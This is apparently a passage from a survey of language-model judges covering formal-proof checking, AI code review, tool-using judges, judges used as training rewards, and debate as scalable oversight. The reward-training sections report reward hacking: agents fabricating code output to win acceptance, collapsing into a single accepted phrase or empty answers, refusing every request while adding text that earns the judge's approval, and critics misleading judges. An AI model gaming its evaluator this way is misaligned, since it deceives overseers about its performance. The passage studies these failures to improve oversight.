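Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a solution to a problem about fluid flow. For one estimate, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean version needs five. For another, the two use different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs the usual peer review, but they don't claim it is wrong. OpenAI told the Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

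Comparing a paper with its Lean code still requires a judge that understands mathematics. In LeanTrail, the tool Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) present in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, a program traces whether a proof depends on a "sorry" anywhere, and a language model decides only whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. The model isn't told whether the proof is complete, so its mistakes can't cause an unproved statement to be marked as proved. In one project, the tool found a theorem with the kind of error described above. The paper required a single constant for all cases, but the Lean statement allowed it to vary between cases.

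The researchers tested two judges on 98 definitions and results from three projects. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, LeanTrail assigned the correct status to 91.8% of them, and with GPT-6 Sol to 92.5%. The judges' strictness differed much more than their accuracy:

| Judge | Faithful, fully proved items that it recognised | Items reported as fully formalised that were not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.7% | 17.9% |
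| GPT-6 Sol | 52.4% | 0% |

Only seven of the 98 items were faithful and fully proved, so both columns are based on few cases. GPT-6 Sol rejected some faithful statements over differences that the human annotators considered immaterial, such as a rounded threshold. Requiring several acceptances from either judge would have changed little, because each judge gave the same result in all three runs for 96 or 97 of the 98 items, including most of those it got wrong. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm every item that the tool reports as fully formalised. That person has to compare the statements and definitions but can leave the proof to Lean.

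## Reviewing code when people must act on the judge's warnings

In code review, the judge usually writes warnings instead of rejecting a change outright, and a developer has to read each one and decide whether to act on it. Developers' attention can therefore limit throughput more than compute does, whereas rejecting an attempt in the proof searches mostly just used more compute.

That attention is already scarce. In a 2026 Harvard paper described in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that developers produced 30% more code with AI but did not complete significantly more software. The average review took 10.48 days instead of 7.03.

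### How many warnings developers read for each fault

Suppose 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious fault, and an operator can choose between two judges:

| Judge | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Warnings read per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 5.2 |
| Quiet | 35 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 1.5 |

The noisy judge has a TNR of 90% and a TPR of 80%, and the quiet one has a TNR of 70% and a TPR of 98%. In papers on code review, "recall" means the TNR, the share of real faults found, and "precision" means the share of warnings that are right. Precision is 19% for the noisy judge and 65% for the quiet one.

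If developers check every warning, the noisy judge finds ten more faults but produces 181 more warnings. At 15 minutes per warning, each extra fault takes about 4.5 hours of work. That is little time to spend catching a fault that would take a payment system offline, but a lot for most other faults.

If developers only have time for 54 warnings, they would find 35 faults using the quiet judge and about ten using a random 54 of the noisy judge's warnings. Even without a fixed limit, developers who skip more than 22% of the noisy judge's warnings would find fewer faults than with the quiet judge.

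The quiet judge is more cautious than the noisy one, and it also discriminates better. By the signal detection formulas in the first section, if the noisy judge were cautious enough to raise only 19 false alarms, it would find about 26 faults, nine fewer than the quiet judge finds.

### OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The results are the company's own. They chose to give up some recall for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They want each finding to be worth more than it costs:

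P × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm > 0

where P is the probability that the finding is correct. Solving for P gives the point at which a warning is worthwhile:

P > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a warning takes 15 minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 15. A fault that would waste five hours is then worth reporting at a probability of 10%, but one that would waste an hour needs a probability of 40%. The formula favours a judge that gives few warnings when checking is slow, or when false alarms make developers ignore later warnings.

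Checking can be slow. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several comments that had seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed the reviewer was right. If checking takes an hour, the five-hour fault must have a probability of at least 24% to justify the check.

Developers can adjust the trade-off themselves by asking for only the most certain and critical issues or for as many findings as possible. They can put such instructions in AGENTS.md, a file that guides coding agents working on a project.

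The team trained the reviewer to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments, but the published account gives few details of the training. They treated this as a separate task from the automated checks used to train code-writing models. Oversensitivity is acceptable in those checks, which can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks.

Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. When the team gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training improved it further. Experienced engineers rated the comments, but Trębacz says they found it hard to assess those on code they didn't maintain, so the ratings are probably noisy.

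The team also varied the reviewer's compute on a set of issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code. More compute mostly reduced false alarms. Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on human code at every budget, and recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The test did not include issues that the earlier reviewer missed, so true recall could be much lower.

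By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for review. Trębacz and colleagues report these results from deployment:

- The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself.
- Authors changed their code after 46% of the comments on those pull requests, compared with 53% on human-written ones.
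- Within OpenAI, the figure was 52.7%.
- More than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive.

The team takes the similar rates for Codex and human code as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's work. But the rates cover only comments the reviewer made. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and a fault it misses in both roles would not appear in the rates.

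In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025. The company also tested how well the reviewer enforced project-specific rules. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026), the reviewer covered 58% of them without guidance and 98% once they were written into AGENTS.md. A more capable judge might not have helped as much, since it can't reliably guess unwritten rules.

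### What independent researchers measured

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI review comments on 341 open-source projects. Developers marked 54.8% of Codex's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's, although a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. The Codex rate is close to OpenAI's own figures.

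Functional defects accounted for 18% of Copilot's resolved comments and 89% of Codex's. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code, which may be easier to accept, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that it finds more faults.

The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice but not marked the comment as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Comments that lacked context about what developers intended therefore wasted more attention than factually mistaken ones, at least among the few unresolved comments that got a reply.

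Resolution rates don't measure missed faults, so other researchers use pull requests with known defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 pull requests that had each introduced a bug developers later fixed. The best reviewers found about a third of these bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, although language-model judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that looked only at its comments would greatly overestimate its performance.

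When GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini criticised and revised their own reviews in this test, both found about 33% of the bugs, but the share of useful comments was 17 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2. The effect of self-criticism is less clear. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the study, found that it added noise, but the later version found that it made comments more useful and increased the number of bugs found.

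In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a separate coding agent revised each change according to the AI reviewer's comments, and tests then checked whether the revision had fixed the problems human reviewers had raised. Tools including Codex, Claude Code and Devin Review identified only about 40% of those problems.

Reviewers also differ greatly in how much they write. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own tool with Claude Code and Codex on a benchmark of known issues:

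| Reviewer | Known issues found | Comments matching a known issue | Comments read per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% | about 13 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% | 6 |
| Codex | 5% | 28% | 4 |
| OpenCodeReview | 12–20% | 25–38% | 3–4 |

Some comments that matched nothing may describe real faults missing from the benchmark's list, so the last column probably overstates the noise. Within Claude Code, the newer Opus model was less strict than the older one. It found about half as many issues, and a larger share of its comments matched. A small model can also be the stricter one. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63% of the issues with 58% precision, while GPT-5.2 found 56% with 62% precision.

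It is harder to tell how AI review affects a project. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that developers merged 45% of the pull requests that only bots had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. They attribute the gap to noisy comments, but they measured noise only in abandoned pull requests, without merged ones for comparison. The gap may also exist partly because people declined to review the changes that looked least promising.

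### Judges that open files and run tests

An ordinary language-model judge decides from the material in its prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Agent-as-a-Judge" for a judge that chooses and runs checks, such as tests, before it decides. It adds each result to the information it already has, then either chooses another check or gives its verdict.

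A judge that only reads a patch must be able to predict what the code will do. With tools, it can run the code on an awkward input and check the output, but it still has to find that input and recognise that the output is wrong.

The name comes from a 2024 study that tried such a judge on 55 development tasks. The judge could map a project's structure and locate, read and search its files, and it had a memory for earlier findings. The memory helped little and may have carried errors forward, according to You and colleagues.

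The survey's assessment became more cautious within a year. In January, You and colleagues expected these judges to give more robust and verifiable verdicts. In November, they compared five of them with three judges that reason without such checks, and found that the five had no general advantage. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better answer, TIR-Judge, which uses tools, scored 83.7%, while the best of the three judges without checks scored 73.9%. The other four judges with checks scored between 50% and 67%. On JudgeBench, a similar test, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best judge without checks scored 67.7%.

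The judges differed in their underlying models as well as their tools. In both tests, the judge also chooses between finished answers, which gives it little to investigate. Neither test can show how much a judge gains from opening a repository.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested judges that could. Two of them work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI review every code submission. Three Claude models reviewed 90 patches written by AI agents for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter ones. The judges could read the repository and write and run their own tests. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers:

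| Judge | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | medium | 33 | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
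| Haiku 5.5 | medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Even with tools, every judge accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Extra effort mostly helped the judges catch more faults, whereas in OpenAI's test it mostly reduced false alarms. The instructions may explain the difference, since Shen and colleagues told the judges to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Most settings produced so few false alarms that there was little to reduce.

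Haiku at high effort caught almost as many wrong patches as Opus at medium effort for 8% of the price, but its extra false alarms could cost more in developers' time than it saves in fees. At these error rates, if 50 of 1,000 changes were faulty, Haiku would raise about 109 false alarms and Opus about 54. Haiku would save $87 in fees but take almost 14 more hours of developers' time, at 15 minutes per false alarm. This estimate is based on Haiku wrongly rejecting four sound patches and Opus two, a difference that could easily be chance. An operator who wants to save money with a small judge should first measure its false alarms on a few hundred sound changes.

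The acceptance rates may look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test checked behaviour that the original request did not require, according to a language model's review of the labels. In 111 of the 290 cases where a judge accepted a wrong patch, its comments described the defect that made the patch wrong, but the judge treated it as unimportant or outside the request. To fix that, the operator needs to state more clearly which defects matter, rather than ask for a more capable judge.

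Tools can also make warnings quicker to check. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, either a specific input with its output or a command with its result. If a reproduction cut the time to check a warning from 15 minutes to 5, checking the noisy judge's 235 warnings in the earlier example would take about 20 hours instead of 59.

### Cost, delay and filtering

Gathering evidence takes more compute and time, particularly when each check depends on the result of the last. It also gives the judge more ways to fail. You et al. note that a judge can investigate the wrong claim, misread a tool's output, or follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it examines.

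Review times vary widely. Opus at high effort typically took under a minute in Shen and colleagues' test. Anthropic's Code Review, which runs several agents on each pull request, takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'* from March 2026. That delay matters little if the change then waits days for a human reviewer, but it is long for a developer who wants a check before submitting.

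Based on Anthropic's own figures, the expense seems more worthwhile for large changes. Reviews produced an average of 7.5 findings for changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 for changes of fewer than 50. If reviewing a large change costs $25 and a small one $15, each finding costs about $3 in the large change and $30 in the small one. The company also says that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but precision may be lower than 99% because engineers may ignore an incorrect finding without marking it.

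Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses more judges for riskier code changes (Cloudflare, *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026). Changes of up to ten lines get one reviewer and a coordinator. Large changes and anything related to security get up to seven specialised reviewers. Mid-tier and cheaper models search for problems. The coordinator, a top-tier model except on the smallest changes, then removes duplicates and false alarms, and checks uncertain findings against the source code.

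This reverses the usual order of a cascade. The strong judge checks the warnings that the cheap judges raised, so that people have fewer to read, rather than looking for faults they missed. In the example with 50 faulty changes, suppose a coordinator removed 90% of the noisy judge's false alarms and 10% of its correct warnings. That would leave 19 false alarms and about 40 correctly flagged faults. Developers would read 1.5 warnings per fault found, as with the quiet judge, and find five more faults.

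Cloudflare also leans towards approval. Its system blocks a change over a critical finding but not over a single warning, and a developer can override it in an emergency by commenting "break glass".

When a judge gives fewer warnings, developers may treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe, a risk that Trębacz and colleagues take seriously. Many changes already get little visible human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though some people may have read them without commenting.

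Suppose developers reviewing alone would catch 30 of the 50 faults. If they add the quiet judge and keep reviewing as carefully as before, and their misses are independent of the judge's, 6 faults get through. If they read only what the judge flags, at least 15 get through.

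## When the judge's verdict is the agent's training reward

Developers also use judges to train agents. The agent answers each problem several times, the judge scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the agent to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge's mistakes do more damage here than in filtering or code review, because accepting a wrong answer also makes the agent more likely to give similar answers in future.

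The limit on resampling assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same. They can change during training because the agent's answers change.

### How false rejections slow learning

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. Each answer then gets

advantage = (its reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

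Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts every answer in a group, or rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that problem.

A judge with a TPR of 0.95 rewards 95 of every 100 correct attempts, and a judge with a TPR of 0.5 rewards only 50. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem on 5% of attempts and makes eight attempts, and the judge rejects all the wrong ones. The chance that at least one attempt earns a reward is

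1 − (1 − 0.05 × TPR)^8

This is 32% with the first judge and 18% with the second. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, at least 94% of groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers with either judge. False rejections therefore slow learning most on hard problems, where Zhou and colleagues found that judges make most of these errors.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a judge's errors are random. The result depends on

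J = TPR + TNR − 1

On average, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J / √(a(1 − a)), where a is the acceptance rate. In the first section's example, where the agent is right 60% of the time, this gap is 1.07 for the lenient judge, 1.30 for the strict one and 2.04 for a perfect one. The strict judge gives a stronger learning signal than the lenient one, even though it rejects a quarter of the correct answers.

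According to this theory, an agent trained by a judge with any J above 0 eventually becomes as accurate as one trained by a perfect judge. If J is below 0, the agent gets steadily worse. In tests on Python problems with artificially altered verdicts, the change from improving to getting worse did occur at about J = 0.

However, real training runs stop before reaching that eventual outcome. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with J = 0.3, the agents in these tests finished with scores of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Tolerance of errors also varies between agents. In another study that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they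 reversed the rewards on 30%.

Simple programs that compare final answers are a common source of false rejections, because they may not recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps such a program as the main checker and uses a small language model to review rejected answers. A similar system in the survey improved the trained agent by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer.

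### How agents learn to trigger false acceptances

An agent can't learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to cause consistent ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time:

| Added error | Effect on the agent's accuracy |
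|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejecting correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepting answers close to the correct one | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepting any answer with a certain polite word | Stalled at 64.3% |
| Accepting any answer with a certain programming word | Fell to 0.6% |

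When the checker made no errors, the agent's accuracy reached 85.6%. The polite word did less damage than the programming word because the agent could add it to a sound calculation. With the programming word, the agent wrote code and made up its output. The checker rewarded those answers, and the agent stopped doing the arithmetic. A checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left the agent few differences in reward to learn from.

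The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. The collapse occurred even though the checker very rarely accepted wrong answers at first. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but only caused accuracy to stall. An operator who compares judges by their TNR on a fixed set of answers could therefore choose the more harmful one.

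Language-model judges have weaknesses of this kind too. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which 94% of the agent's outputs ended up as the same short phrase, which the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Using a reliable checker on some steps helps, but if the judge has a severe weakness, many steps need one. In Egashira and colleagues' setting, when a perfect checker handled every tenth step, training that would otherwise have stalled was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, so a cheap judge could replace at most half of the reliable checks.

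### Larger and more accurate judges

A more capable judge can make a large difference to training. In one study in the survey, an agent reached a best reward of 0.704 when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. In another, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the agent worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In a third study, which trained agents to answer medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training under a weak judge but didn't grow under a strong one.

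Other studies found small benefits. One checker was far more accurate than a standard program on fixed answers, but using it for training added only 0.8 points. Adding a model judge to a rule-based checker added 2.3 points but made training take 25.7% longer. Larger judges also weren't reliably better at resisting meaningless text that triggers acceptance.

These results are compatible if a judge's accuracy matters less than whether the agent can find and repeatedly trigger the judge's mistakes. A judge may also become less accurate as the agent improves. Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch fewer of a strong agent's mistakes, which suggests this, but they compared separate agents. The survey found no direct measurement of such a drop during training.

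### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied judges for ordinary requests that have no single correct answer. They defined success by the scores of a reference judge, the stronger model gpt-oss-120b, which rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to give the same scores, some immediately and others after reasoning. They then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward to train three agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

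The table compares six of the judges. Agreement with the reference judge would be 100 if the scores always matched and about 0 if they matched only by chance. The last column describes the score that the reference judge gave the agents as training went on:

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Agents' score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
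| 14B, immediate score, with criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose slowly, then steeply |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose slowly, then steeply |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

Most agents eventually got almost full marks from whichever judge trained them. By then, agents trained by judges that scored immediately were getting much lower scores from the reference judge than they had earlier. With a larger judge of this type, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall.

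The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did better in training than the 14-billion-parameter judge, although it agreed less with the reference judge on fixed answers. Longer reasoning also helped, as the reference judge gave higher scores to agents trained by a judge that averaged 982 tokens of reasoning than to those trained by judges that averaged 43 or 200. Reasoning didn't make up for a very small model, since agents trained by a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse, though less severely.

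But the high scores didn't reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B agent trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's verdicts. In all of them, the agent refused a request and added text that led the judge to approve the refusal. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against this didn't help.

The agent also fooled another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the agent's answers to those of a Gemini 2.0 model about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. That was higher than Gemini 2.5's score of 85.2%. On harder practical requests, the agent scored only 39.1%, but a version trained on comparisons between answers scored 86.2%, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3. The two agents based on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

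Agents trained with the reasoning judges probably got high scores from the reference judge because the reasoning judges had learned from its reasoning and shared its weaknesses. An agent that found a way to fool a reasoning judge could then fool the reference judge too. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have detected the problem. The study also has no ratings from people, so it can't show that reasoning judges train more useful agents.

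Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the agent and another 32 to run the judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,840 GPU-hours. Judges that compare answers need even more compute, because a group of eight answers requires 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. Training with them took about six times as long.

### Debate with a weaker judge

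In debate, a critic comments on the agent's answer before the judge decides. The judge may be able to check a specific objection even if it couldn't have found the error itself. Researchers hope this will let weaker models, and eventually people, supervise stronger ones.

Early results were mixed. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate clearly helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but it helped little or not at all when the judge had the same information.

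Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to the case where the judge sees everything. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. The same model acted as agent and critic, and the critic was free to agree with the answer. The researchers compared several formats:

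- The judge sees only the answer.
- The agent also defends its answer, a format called consultancy.
- The judge sees the answer and the critic's first assessment of it.
- In a full debate, the agent and the critic also argue over two rounds.

The table shows false acceptances and then false rejections, each as a share of all verdicts:

| Agent and critic | Judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Full debate |
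|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 17.0% / 4.7% | 16.0% / 3.5% | 8.7% / 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 13.3% / 10.8% | 18.3% / 0.8% | 8.3% / 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | 16.0% / 21.0% | 27.7% / 2.5% | 18.5% / 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.0% / 3.7% | 13.5% / 4.6% | 13.5% / 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 11.3% / 13.8% | 13.3% / 10.3% | 14.9% / 7.5% |

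Debate was clearly better than consultancy for the first three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, debate raised J from about 0.35 to 0.62. That would make the judge a much better source of reward if its errors were random. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train any agents, so they couldn't test whether an agent would learn to exploit the remaining errors.

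### Why the judges accepted too much

False acceptances outnumbered false rejections for all five pairs in both consultancy and full debate, even though most of the agents' answers were correct. In the first pair's debates, the judge accepted a third of the wrong answers and rejected under 5% of the correct ones. The pattern was weaker when judges saw only the answer, and two of them then made more false rejections.

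On ARC, the judges usually accepted the agent's description of the rule and checked the answer against that description instead of the examples. This happened in 89–100% of their false acceptances. In one puzzle, the agent claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, some mirrored. Opus 4.5 rechecked cells the agent had already checked, then accepted the answer, although the third example contradicted the rule. After a debate on the same puzzle, Opus 4.5 compared the claim with the examples and rejected the answer.

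On code, the gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B judges mostly repeated the agent's or critic's claims without testing them. Judges also often ran only the test cases from the discussion. In false rejections, by contrast, the judges usually did their own work but made a mistake in it.

A critic helps when it gives the judge something specific to check. One program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The judge ran the examples from the problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes has a sum of at least 5, but the program also accepted requests for smaller sums. The judge confirmed this with its own test and rejected the program.

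The two pairs that didn't benefit had critics that were no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Their judges also did less checking when a critic was present. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. A language model labelled the verdicts, and no person checked its labels. Five pairs are too few to establish when debate works. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) draws the more pessimistic conclusion stated in its title.

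### Training an agent through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. It gave eight verdicts on each answer, and the agent's reward r was the share of verdicts that accepted the answer. The model being trained also played the critic, whose reward was 1 − r.

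| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Its larger benefit came later in training, when it kept accuracy close to its peak. With the judge alone, the agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The agent added more and more text aimed at influencing the judge, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Staying near the peak matters because an operator without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

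The rewards influenced behavior more than the instructions did. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it got more reward for objecting. Likewise, agents instructed to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly.

Critics can exploit a judge too. In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think that without such limits, critics would usually learn to exploit the judge. A 2026 study by Wells and others also found that debate training made agents more accurate at mathematics while critics learned to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, which may explain their better result.

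Even an honest critic may struggle to persuade a weak judge. When researchers trained a critic with the correct answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

### The cost of debate and of a stronger judge

Elasky and colleagues estimated the cost per task of each format, excluding the agent's original answer:

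| Agent and judge | Answer only | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.55 |

For these three pairs, a single critique was about as useful as a full debate, and the two formats led to the same verdict on 94–99% of tasks. The extra rounds at least doubled the cost without improving the verdicts.

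The researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B. The scores below, called macro-F1, run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers:

| What the judge sees | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Answer and one critique | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Full debate | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The smaller judge with one critique did better than the larger judge alone, and using the larger judge as well added nothing. Elasky and colleagues don't give a price for the larger judge, but it would be cheaper than the smaller judge with a critique only if it cost less than about 1.3 times as much per task as the smaller judge alone. Part of the difference between the judges came from the prompt. A simpler prompt raised the smaller judge's score on answers alone from 0.66 to 0.75 at no extra cost, though a similar change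 made gpt-oss-20B worse.

Debate requires extra critiques and also slows the agent's training. Kenton and colleagues used half of each batch to train the critic and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so the agent took longer to reach its best accuracy. They also tried the simpler option of critics that didn't learn alongside the agent, but the results were no better than with the judge alone.

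An extra round of debate can partly replace a stronger judge in training. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With one critique, the weakened judge became unreliable much sooner than the normal judge. When the agent could also reply to the critique, the weakened judge trained an agent almost as accurate as one trained by the normal judge with a single critique. The agent's reply has at most 150 visible words, but the agent also reasons privately before writing it. The paper doesn't report how much compute this takes, so it isn't clear which option uses less.
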